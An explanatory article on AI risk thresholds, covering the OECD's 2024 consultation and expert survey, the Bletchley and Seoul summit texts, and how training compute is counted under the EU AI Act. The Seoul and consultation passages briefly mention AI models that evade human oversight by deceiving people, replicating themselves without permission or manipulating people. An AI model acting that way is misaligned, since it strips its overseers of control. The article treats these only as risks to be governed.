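# Public consultations on AI risk thresholds: how thresholds for frontier systems are proposed and what is contested

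## What a threshold is and why governments began to consult on them

A threshold for a frontier AI system is a point, fixed in advance, at which further duties or safeguards apply to a model or its developer. Frontier systems are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The duties may range from telling a regulator that the model exists to a ban on release. Since 2023 governments and international bodies have asked companies, researchers and the public to help work out where thresholds should lie. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, made the most direct attempt when it opened its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* in July 2024.

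Fixing a threshold in advance matters because a company that has just spent a year and a lot of money on a model is badly placed to decide how much danger is too much. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, argues that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc. It adds that some of the gravest risks take so much time and money to address that the work has to start well before release.

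### The five pieces

Applying a threshold requires five decisions, though it tends to look like a single number. Someone must decide what to measure (the metric), how much is too much (the value), how to measure it (the procedure), who sets the threshold and determines whether it has been crossed (the decider), and what must happen if it has (the consequence).

Suppose a ministry fears that chatbots will help untrained people grow a dangerous microbe. It commissions a secret exam of 200 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The metric is the percentage of correct answers, and the value is 70. The procedure is that an accredited laboratory gives each new model the exam five times before release. The ministry sets the value, and the laboratory reports whether a model has reached it. If a model reaches it, the consequence is that the developer must notify the ministry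 within 14 days and hold the model back until the ministry accepts its safeguards.

The laboratory then tests a model, and the five scores are 66, 68, 71, 69 and 72. The average, 69.2, is below the line, and the best score, 72, is above it. The ministry did not specify which one counts, and a developer with a say in the matter has an obvious reason to prefer the average. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse questions about microbes before the test, in which case a low score reflects refusals and is little evidence of what the model could do without them. Many arguments about AI thresholds that seem to be about the value are actually about one of the other four pieces.

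### Four types of threshold

People usually sort thresholds by metric. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, reported the results of the OECD consultation together with those of an expert survey that ran alongside it. They worked with four main types:

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model counts, by presumption, as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations.
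- A capability threshold is something a model can do, tied to the safeguards that then become necessary. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.
- A risk threshold is a probability and severity of harm. A regulator might forbid any release that carries more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a thousand people (the figures are invented).
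- A red line is a capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. In March 2024, as Schuett and colleagues recount, Western and Chinese scientists proposed several, one of which would rule out any AI system that can copy or improve itself unless humans have expressly approved and helped.

The ministry's exam serves as a capability threshold because a developer with good enough safeguards may still release a model that scores 90. If the ministry forbade the release of any model scoring 70 or more, regardless of safeguards, the exam would serve as a red line.

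These terms are less settled than the list suggests. Schuett and colleagues warn that "capability threshold" may be confusing because some practitioners use it to mean a capability paired with safeguards, but readers could also take it to mean the capability alone, with safeguards as a response to crossing it. They also note that OpenAI's safety framework uses "risk thresholds" where other sources use "capability thresholds". The OECD used "risk thresholds" more broadly, in the title of a consultation that covered every type of threshold, including compute thresholds. A respondent who objects to "risk thresholds" may therefore be objecting to any of several things.

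The types differ mainly in how close the metric lies to the harm and how easily anyone can measure it. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, but it is only a proxy. Models trained with more compute have so far tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. Regulators ultimately care about risk. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier AI has no comparable record. It considers capability thresholds an "effective compromise", and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* documents that developers' own safety policies rely on them. An industry body can be expected to favor the type its members already use, but its point about missing data is still valid. The Forum also mentions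 a newer variant, the outcome-based threshold, and cites Meta's framework as an example. Under this approach, the developer names an intolerable outcome, describes scenarios that lead to it, and tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of them.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A compute threshold concerns only the total number of operations, not how fast they are performed. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand of these chips running without pause would need between eleven and twelve days. The unit is easily confused with FLOPS, with a capital S, which usually means floating-point operations per second, a measure of speed. The OECD wrote "FLOPS"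 in its consultation when it cited the European and American totals.

### Two errors and Goodhart's law

Any line makes two kinds of mistake. It catches some harmless models, and it misses some dangerous ones.

Return to the exam, and suppose that developers have submitted twelve models, of which three really could help an amateur grow the microbe. With the pass mark at 70, the ministry catches two of the three, along with one harmless model. It lowers the mark to 60 and catches all three, but now four harmless models come with them. At 80 it bothers nobody needlessly and misses two of the models it was worried about. Moving the value exchanges one error for the other. To reduce both at once the ministry would need a better exam, one that separates the models more cleanly. (It would also need to know which three are dangerous, and in practice nobody hands it that list.)

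Compute thresholds have the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a compute threshold may leave out small models with harmful capabilities and "inundate evaluators" with large, benign ones. Schuett and colleagues quote a respondent to the OECD consultation who similarly complained that a threshold becomes "a decorative measure" if it is set too high, while too many models need scrutiny every year if it is set too low.

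Calibrating a threshold means choosing a value that catches the intended models and few others, and adjusting it as technology changes so that it still does. This is partly a technical job, but the two possible errors affect different people. The developer faces tests and delay when a threshold catches a harmless model, while people who have never heard of the developer may be harmed when it misses a dangerous one. Two parties who agree on every fact can therefore want different thresholds, and a ministry cannot determine from test data how much delay a given reduction in danger is worth. That alone is a decent reason to consult people other than engineers.

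A threshold also changes how developers behave. Schuett and colleagues state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A developer can tune its model to fail a few exam questions and score 68, just below the threshold of 70, while leaving it just as useful to the amateur with the microbe. It can also stop training slightly short of 10^25 FLOP. How much harm this does depends on how closely the metric tracks the danger. If removing the dangerous knowledge were the only way to score below 70, tuning a model to do so would serve the ministry's purpose.

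### How the question reached governments

In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They also resolved to build risk-based policies, with "appropriate evaluation metrics" and tools for safety testing. The declaration does not use the word "threshold" and leaves open how much risk would be too much.

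The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, took up that question and produced two texts on consecutive days. On 21 May sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, and Zhipu.ai of China. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the commitments. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to monitor how close its models came to them, and to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

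Of the five pieces, the consequence is the firmest, since a promise not to build something is a very strong one. The metric is almost entirely open, because companies may use capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment contexts "and/or other relevant risk factors". The text sets no value, and on procedure it requires only that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached the threshold. The company decides, and it goes ahead if it assesses that the remaining risk is low enough. It should take input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as academics and the public take part. The commitments are voluntary, and the OECD noted two months later that nobody can enforce them.

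On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They singled out two ways a model could pose severe risks. It could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia "to identify thresholds" at which the risk would be severe without appropriate safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. China, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, took part in Seoul but did not sign.

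Accounts of this statement soon overstated what the ministers had agreed. In its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the UK government announced that countries had agreed "to develop shared risk thresholds", and by July the OECD was writing that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting" them. That is a fair description of what the companies did, but the ministers had committed only to a plan to collaborate and an ambition to have proposals.

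Identifying thresholds together with outsiders meant consulting them, and the OECD's call for input followed in July. The OECD explained that critics considered the existing compute thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and that some people doubted voluntary commitments would be enough. Its six questions covered whether compute thresholds were appropriate, which other types would be valuable, how to set and measure them, and what should happen when one is crossed. Whether to have thresholds at all was still under discussion at the February 2025 summit in France, where the first panel of *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), a side event that the OECD organised with the UK AI Safety Institute, was titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?"

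### Ways of consulting

Authorities and researchers gather views on AI thresholds in several ways, all of which draw on people who volunteered or were picked. Percentages from these consultations describe only the people who took part, whereas an opinion poll uses a sample drawn to represent a whole population and can be used to estimate what that population thinks.

In an open call for comments, the organiser publishes questions and anyone may answer. The OECD's consultation was an open call, and 45 people took part. Open-ended questions can bring up objections and metrics that the organisers never thought of, which is why Schuett and colleagues ran an open call alongside a survey with fixed statements. An open call cannot show how common a view is, because respondents select themselves. A company facing a costly duty has more reason to respond than a citizen whom the duty would make very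 slightly safer.

A targeted consultation goes to parties the authority selects, such as developers whose models are near the proposed threshold or laboratories that might do the testing. These parties can supply facts that nobody else has, such as what a test costs or how many models the threshold would cover, but they often have money at stake. Researchers use a similar method when they convene workshops. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a roundtable in Berkeley and a virtual workshop with people from industry, government, academia and civil society. According to the paper, participants do not necessarily endorse its recommendations, so an employee's name on the participant list does not show that the company agrees.

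Notice-and-comment is the standard American procedure for making regulations. An agency publishes a draft rule, accepts written comments for a set period, and must address the significant ones when it issues the final rule. Commenters respond to specific wording, so they can show that a definition would cover a university laboratory or that a deadline is unworkable. The agency weighs the arguments rather than counting votes, so ten thousand copies of one letter count as one argument.

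In an expert survey, everyone answers the same questions, so researchers can compare the answers and calculate averages, but those averages depend on who takes part. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey on safety measures, 40.8% of the experts came from academia, 39.5% from non-profits and 7.9% from industry. A panel with more people from industry might well have answered differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views between them. The team recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, partly through colleagues' nominations and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey, and the views of the other 663 are unknown.

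The questions also shape the result. Schuett and colleagues put 98 statements about thresholds to their experts but never explicitly asked whether thresholds were appropriate. They concede that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

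## The OECD consultation and expert survey of 2024

The OECD's open call ran on its AI policy website from 26 July to 1 October 2024, and the accompanying expert survey ran from mid-September to mid-October. Schuett and colleagues published both sets of results on 29 August 2025. Both samples were small, with 45 people in the open call and 166 in the survey.

### The open consultation

Anyone could respond to the OECD's *Public consultation on AI risk thresholds* (2024) by posting in a comment thread under its six questions. Participants logged in with a Google, Microsoft or Apple account, or signed up with Disqus, a comment-hosting service. The OECD advertised the consultation in a blog post, by email and on LinkedIn, and extended the deadline from 10 September to 1 October. The list of participants includes the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, several policy researchers, two employees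 of a trade association and someone using the apparent pseudonym Herp Derpingson. The OECD encouraged participants to discuss one another's comments, so the answers are less independent than answers to sealed questionnaires would be.

Two policy analysts drew up a list of themes, labelled the comments separately, then compared their labels and settled the differences. They then counted how many participants raised each point. Fourteen people wrote that compute thresholds quickly go out of date. The other 31 may have disagreed, or they may not have thought of it.

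Participants commented most on training compute, and 25 argued that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. Fourteen expected compute thresholds to go out of date, and four feared that they would weaken oversight, for instance of smaller models that are still dangerous. Nineteen valued compute because it indicates a model's capabilities early enough to act before development or deployment. Twelve liked that it is quantifiable and six that it is enforceable, while simplicity, objectivity and ease of outside verification were each mentioned by three. One respondent pointed out that compute also rises with cost, so a threshold would apply to well-funded developers and spare small ones.

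A person can think compute is a crude proxy and still want it as a first filter, so these views conflict less than they appear to. Twenty-six participants wanted compute thresholds only alongside other types, three thought them sufficient alone, and four strongly opposed using them. The analysts gave each comment a single label on this question, so the three groups should not overlap. If they don't, 33 of the 45 participants took a position, and nearly four-fifths of them wanted a combination.

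Participants also discussed other types of threshold. Nineteen brought up capability thresholds, and 14 brought up the context in which a system is deployed and how many users it reaches. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, though one respondent objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Eleven focused on autonomy, such as a system's ability to replicate itself or to manipulate people as well as an expert could. Data quality had six mentions, economic impact five, transparency three and algorithmic efficiency two.

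These figures are a poor basis for ranking the types, because the OECD asked a separate question about compute but asked about all other types together. Eleven people raising autonomy unprompted may well reflect more concern than 25 people criticising compute when asked about it.

For systems above a threshold, 15 participants proposed continuous monitoring and testing, and 13 wanted rules on accountability and liability. Ten wanted detailed safeguards to be mandatory, and five favored third-party evaluation through licensing or certification. One thought developers should notify their board, the government and an independent public body, and another wanted developers to publish their safety plans and development roadmaps. Schuett and colleagues report no count of participants who proposed a pause or a ban, although companies had accepted that consequence in Seoul two months before the consultation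 opened.

Twelve participants recommended finding the right threshold through expert assessment, 10 through scenario planning and eight through public consultation. Another eight suggested borrowing from existing frameworks and safety rules, including the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. Four suggested adaptive testing, in which the tests change along with the systems.

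### Who answered the call

The submissions vary widely in how much they offer. *Comments of ACT* is a letter of about a page from ACT | The App Association, a trade association for small technology companies. The association supports "responsible and pro-innovation governance" and urges the OECD to align with two of its own documents, a set of AI policy principles and a framework that divides up responsibilities in healthcare AI. It proposes no threshold and takes no position on compute. At most, the letter answers the OECD's first question, which asked for useful publications. Both signatories appear on the participant list, which may partly explain why the list has 47 entries for 45 participants.

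Other participants had worked on the subject at length. One of them, Eva Behrens, co-wrote *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* with Özcan, a study comparing nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. They found that in these industries a government agency commonly defines how much risk is acceptable, the company has to demonstrate that its product is safe enough, and outside inspectors check. AI companies mostly govern themselves. The study also notes that safety thresholds have often been introduced only after a disaster. The United States, for example, introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several had failed in that decade.

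Behrens and Özcan's think tank, the International Center for Future Generations, applied the same reasoning in its *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*. It asked for interim thresholds and a commitment to keep updating them, arguing that reasonable but imperfect thresholds protect the public better than waiting does. This is a fair reply to the 14 people who worried about outdated numbers, provided that someone does the updating.

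Participants also recommended publications. The most popular, named by 11 people, was a paper on risk thresholds that Schuett himself had co-written. A paper on compute thresholds was second, with eight mentions. Its co-author Lennart Heim took part in both the consultation and the survey. A critique of compute thresholds by Sara Hooker, another participant, was third, with seven. The call was open to everyone, but it seems to have reached mostly people who were already in the debate, and several of them recommended each other's work.

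### What the experts agreed on

Invitations to the survey went to 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it. Of these 379 people, 166 (43.8%) took part. They rated their agreement with 98 statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and could also answer "I don't know" or skip a statement. Around 160 people responded to each of the first statements but only about 113 to each of the last, so the later averages come from the more patient or more interested respondents. Of those who gave their background, 25.9% worked in academia, 24.1% in the public sector, 21.6% in the private sector and 20.7% in civil society. Nearly a third lived in the United States.

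Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold (mean score 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also agreed strongly that companies should examine a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), that thresholds need periodic updates (1.47), and that governments should be able to enforce the consequences (1.46). They suspected companies of downplaying risks, deliberately or otherwise, to stay below a threshold (1.44).

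Some of this agreement is not very informative, because hardly anyone would deny that thresholds should be justified (a mean of 1.42) or should account for uncertainty (1.38), and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements anyway. The rejections are more informative because they go against that tendency. Respondents rejected letting AI companies alone set thresholds (-1.43) and letting companies set them for now and governments eventually (-1.03). They also rejected, less strongly, a single risk threshold for all unacceptable risks (-0.67), a single compute threshold (-0.53) and thresholds set by governments alone (-0.42).

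Schuett and colleagues correctly conclude that respondents did not want thresholds set solely by companies or governments, but respondents objected much more strongly to companies (a mean of -1.43) than to governments (-0.42). The first score lies between "somewhat disagree" and "strongly disagree", while the second is nearer to neutral than to "somewhat disagree". Respondents favoured a panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). On average, they were neutral about governments setting outer bounds within which companies choose their own thresholds (-0.03). When asked whose input to seek, they gave the highest score to academic and research institutions (1.43), followed by civil society (1.28), intergovernmental organisations (1.19), companies (1.12) and the people most affected (1.04). The general public came last (0.66), even though the exercise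 included a public consultation, and some respondents doubted that laypeople know enough about the technology to contribute much.

Respondents most favored checking whether systems had crossed thresholds before deployment (mean 1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with every new version (1.30). Support was weaker for checks during training (0.83) and weaker still for checks before training (0.46). Respondents preferred that accredited third parties do the checking (1.28), rather than state actors (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). When the statement covered "unaccredited or accredited" auditors, the mean fell to 0.46, so accreditation evidently mattered a lot to respondents.

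### The metric they wanted and the metric they could check

The answers on what a threshold should measure are harder to reconcile. Respondents put verification and enforcement near the top of their list, and both are easiest with compute, yet compute thresholds had the least support of any type. The mean for having some thresholds based on training compute was 0.28, compared with 1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds, 1.01 for red lines, and 0.94 for thresholds based on other factors, such as the number of users.

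However, respondents agreed that the metrics they preferred are hard to measure. They saw the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk as an obstacle to risk thresholds (1.23), and the limitations of model evaluations as an obstacle to capability thresholds (1.21). They also agreed that, for many risks, experts lack a shared threat model, meaning an account of how a capability would lead to a particular harm (1.06).

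Someone can want thresholds to be verifiable and, without quite contradicting themselves, conclude that developing better tests matters more than settling for a metric that measures the wrong thing. But a government that had to write a rule in 2024 could not have acted on all of these answers together.

Most respondents seem to have favoured a compromise in which compute serves as a filter. They agreed fairly strongly that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks (1.20), and more weakly that it should be used to pick out systems for further scrutiny (0.68). They had no clear idea how to set the threshold. They gave a mean score of 0.31 to the suggestion that it should be informed by scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with more data and computation. Respondents rejected a single compute threshold but barely supported having two or more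 (0.24). These two statements also drew the largest shares of "I don't know" in the survey, 12.4% and 13.7%.

For capability thresholds, respondents thought threat models should inform the choice (1.05). They gave less support to uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model (0.61), and to deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (0.54). For risk thresholds, they favored expert opinion (0.63), the thresholds of other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) almost equally. They were neutral on inferring acceptable risk from the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving (-0.02).

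### What should follow a crossing

Respondents wanted stronger reactions as the metric moved closer to the harm. The survey put some of the same consequences to them for three types of threshold, with these means:

| If a model crosses the threshold, the company should | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Red line |
|---|---|---|---|
| notify the government | 0.65 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| notify an independent public body | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
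| notify its board of directors | no statement | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| pause development and deployment | no statement | 0.83, if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place | 1.27 |

The most popular consequence of crossing a compute threshold was a further risk assessment (0.97), which fits the idea of compute thresholds as a filter. For capability thresholds, it was additional safeguards (1.23). Respondents also supported having the company prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough (0.97). But they agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which level of capability (1.13). This is a serious gap, because a capability threshold needs to specify both a level of capability and the safeguards required at that level.

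Responses on risk thresholds were similar. Respondents agreed that there should be a level above which risk is unacceptable (mean 1.25) and that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22). The mean response was 0.00 to the statement that, because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not be part of a strict rule such as a ban on deployment. As a group, the experts supported a limit on acceptable risk but took no position on whether a system that exceeds it may be released.

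### Where they split

Schuett and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of responses. Respondents disagreed most about basing some thresholds on training compute (0.97), followed by using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development (0.958), setting separate thresholds for open models (0.945), making companies primarily responsible for identifying and implementing safeguards (0.919), and verification by unaccredited or accredited auditors (0.903).

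On this scale, the standard deviation would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed. The experts were far less divided than that, even over compute. Many gave mild or neutral answers. For example, almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be expressed as numbers or ranges of numbers.

A sharper division appears when private-sector respondents are compared with everyone else. These are the five largest gaps that Schuett and colleagues report:

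| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | -0.167 | 0.788 |
| Open models should have separate thresholds | -0.417 | 0.515 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 |
| The limitations of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.667 | 1.455 |
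| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | -0.083 | 0.697 |

The first gap matters most for policy, because respondents as a whole supported only one role for compute, as a filter, and private-sector respondents leaned slightly against even that. Schuett and colleagues do not explain why. Private-sector respondents may have been protecting their own interests, since the filter would select companies' models for tests and delay, or people who build models may have a better sense of how loosely compute is related to danger. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. Private-sector respondents were also less worried about the quality of evaluations and less keen to report to a public body, which is consistent with a preference for letting companies test their own models. But "private sector" covers more than frontier developers. The respondents who agreed to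 be named include people from Microsoft, Google and IBM, and also from the consultancy PwC and several much smaller firms, some of which will probably never train a model near a compute threshold.

The gap on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is harder to interpret. The statement proposed separate thresholds for these models without specifying whether they should be stricter or looser, so both agreement and disagreement are ambiguous. For example, a respondent could agree because they think open models are more dangerous, since nobody can recall them after release, or because they want to protect open research from rules written for large companies.

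The private-sector means are based on only 12 or 24 answers. The paper does not give the exact number, but the decimals narrow it down. Every private-sector mean in the table is a whole number of twelfths (-0.167 is -2/12 and -0.417 is -5/12), so the comparison must have used 12 answers or a multiple of 12. The reported sector shares fit a total of 116 people, the number who completed the survey. The private sector's 21.6% share of that is 25 people, which rules out any multiple above 24. With 12 answers, one person switching from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" would move the mean by a third of a point.

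Even so, chance is probably not the whole explanation. The confidence interval for the gap on compute runs from -1.48 to -0.43, well below zero. (The paper prints the lower bound as -0.148, but that interval would not contain the reported gap of -0.955.) The true gap may be smaller than reported, because Schuett and colleagues picked out the largest differences among many statements, and the largest of many noisy differences tend to be exaggerated. The safest reading is that a dozen or two private-sector respondents were noticeably less favorable to compute as a filter than the others, which does not establish what the industry thinks.

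### How far the answers can be trusted

The questions leaned towards thresholds from the beginning. The OECD's launch post said that it is difficult to determine which systems pose a significant risk and how to mitigate it, and that "Risk thresholds can help." It then asked what requirements should be "imposed" on systems that exceed a threshold. Participants could object in their own words, and some questioned whether thresholds are an appropriate tool at all. Objecting was harder in the survey, and four participants thought its fixed format too restrictive for people who rejected its assumptions. A few noted that it seemed to assume that more capable AI is more dangerous, and others that its focus on single models left little room for larger systems or for several systems interacting. So respondents who agreed that risk thresholds should exist were choosing among thresholds rather than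 comparing them with other tools.

Some participants also had ties to the organizers. Francesca Rossi, a co-chair of the OECD expert group on whose behalf the consultation was held, is listed as a participant. The survey respondents who agreed to be named include two OECD employees and two researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Schuett works. At least four people, including Bengio and Heim, are named as participants in both the consultation and the survey, although the paper gives the number as three. A few people in a sample of 166 will hardly shift the averages, but agreement between the consultation and the survey is weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate communities would be.

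The paper contains other small errors. It gives the number of publications recommended by participants as 79, but the categories add up to 78. The 116 people who completed the survey and the 55 who did not add up to 171, not the 166 reported. In the chart of all responses, the headings above three groups of statements appear to be misplaced, so that views on what companies should do after a threshold is crossed are listed under a question about who should verify the crossing. The headings are correctly placed in the text and in the questionnaire in the appendix. These errors don't change the findings, but anyone who reads only the chart will misread the responses to those three questions.

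The survey's age weakens its findings more than the errors do. Respondents answered between August and October 2024, when an American executive order still placed requirements on developers who trained models with more than 10^26 operations. Before the paper came out, the government rescinded the order and the European Union published a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The respondents' judgements about measurement are just as dated, since they concern the model evaluations of 2024. Schuett and colleagues call their results "suggestive rather than authoritative".

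### The Paris session

Karine Perset, who heads the OECD's AI division and co-wrote the survey, presented it in Paris on 7 February 2025 at a two-hour side event to the summit in France. The OECD held the event with the UK AI Safety Institute (soon renamed the AI Security Institute). Speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the Frontier Model Forum, the EU AI Office and the non-profit SaferAI, and specialists in nuclear safety and aerospace engineering described how their fields handle thresholds. The OECD's short account of the event, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, does not attribute remarks to individuals, so readers cannot tell which points came from companies and which from their critics.

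Participants spent much of the discussion on how far AI thresholds can be modeled on those of other industries. The American aviation regulator requires the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be below one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set such a number for frontier AI, because the record of incidents is thin and the systems change constantly and serve many purposes. Someone objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Respondents to the survey a few months earlier were similarly ambivalent. They mildly favored basing risk thresholds on those of other industries (0.61) but agreed somewhat more that such thresholds might not be applicable to AI (0.82).

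The objection about nuclear power has some force, but nuclear regulation is less uniform than the comparison implies. According to Behrens and Özcan, the American regulator requires operators to show that the risk of reactor failure is below one in ten thousand per reactor-year, while the British regulator relies less on fixed numbers and judges each plant's safety argument individually. A mature industry can evidently be regulated with fewer numerical thresholds than people tend to assume.

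Participants also found it hard to translate between types of threshold. A company may decide that a certain probability of mass harm is intolerable, but it can only test whether its AI model answers certain questions or completes certain tasks. To connect the two, it needs to model how the risk arises, and uncertainty about how to do this had led to different approaches. Participants thought several types of evaluation would help, including studies with human subjects, which can also reveal risks that nobody was looking for.

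Companies agreed on which dangers to watch, and their frameworks often set capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Participants warned that this agreement might reflect groupthink and asked for regular reassessment against a broader range of harms. They also cautioned against applying one standard of evidence to every risk, since cybercrime is an established problem and the risks of autonomy are newer.

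Participants noted that expressing a threshold as a probability can hide the value judgement behind it. They wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to stay involved in setting thresholds. The OECD and the British institute afterwards left some questions open, including which accounting and evaluation methods suit each type of threshold, how to make thresholds harder to game, and what should happen when a system crosses one.

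## Training compute as a trigger

Training compute had the least support of any metric in the OECD's expert survey, yet the EU AI Act uses it for its clearest threshold, set at 10^25 FLOP. To apply a compute threshold, a developer has to add up the operations that went into a model. People disagree about which operations to count and what the total is useful for.

### Counting the operations

A language model takes in its training text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much. Two operations plus four gives the usual approximation:

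training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Pre-training is the long first run in which a model learns to predict text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. Suppose the developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. If this adds 20%, or 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the total becomes 1.08 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The developer may well have decided on the extra training months after pre-training began.

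The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, at its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At a utilisation of 40%, a figure chosen here for illustration, 10,000 of these chips would need about twelve weeks for the pre-training run in the example. Leaving out utilisation would raise the estimate for the same twelve weeks to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold.

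The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute accepts both a hardware method and a more precise formula. The hardware method multiplies chip-days by peak speed and leaves out utilisation, so it overstates the total. This matters little if the method is used as the Forum suggests, for a rough first estimate before a developer turns to the formula. The brief also recommends counting every operation equally, whatever the numerical precision, and accepting any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

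Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting compute is not critical, because the compute used for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. This is reasonable for most models, which are far from the threshold, but less so for a developer trying to stay just below it. If reinforcement learning had added 15% in the example instead of 20%, the total would be 1.035 × 10^25, and the permitted approximations could lower it to 9.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

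### What belongs in the count

Fine-tuning is the later training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerned pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model). Outside developers also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so counting fine-tuning would mean re-measuring every version. A recital of the AI Act instead includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, as long as they happen before deployment.

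The 1% figure is out of date. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, estimates that reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches models to work through problems at length, was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so reasoning training could soon take up most of the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's research service, has the same main title as his earlier paper. It recommends counting by default all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, and then allowing specific exclusions. The study notes that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. The model in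 the worked example is above the threshold under one of Heim's two papers and below it under the other.

Synthetic data is training material that another model has generated. For Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI describes as a relatively extreme case, generating it took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. The same share of the example's 9 × 10^24 would add 2.25 × 10^24, pushing it over 10^25 without any reinforcement learning. The AI Act counts this compute, but the 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, did not. Even under a rule that counts it, it can be unclear which uses of models qualify. The developers of Kimi K2 had models build practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rubrics, and other developers use models to filter or annotate existing data.

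Discarded runs can use a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or to serving users. The Frontier Model Forum would exclude discarded versions and branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The Forum is probably right, even though experiments teach a developer which recipe works and the final model uses that recipe. If failed experiments counted, a model that took many attempts would appear more dangerous than an identical model that took one.

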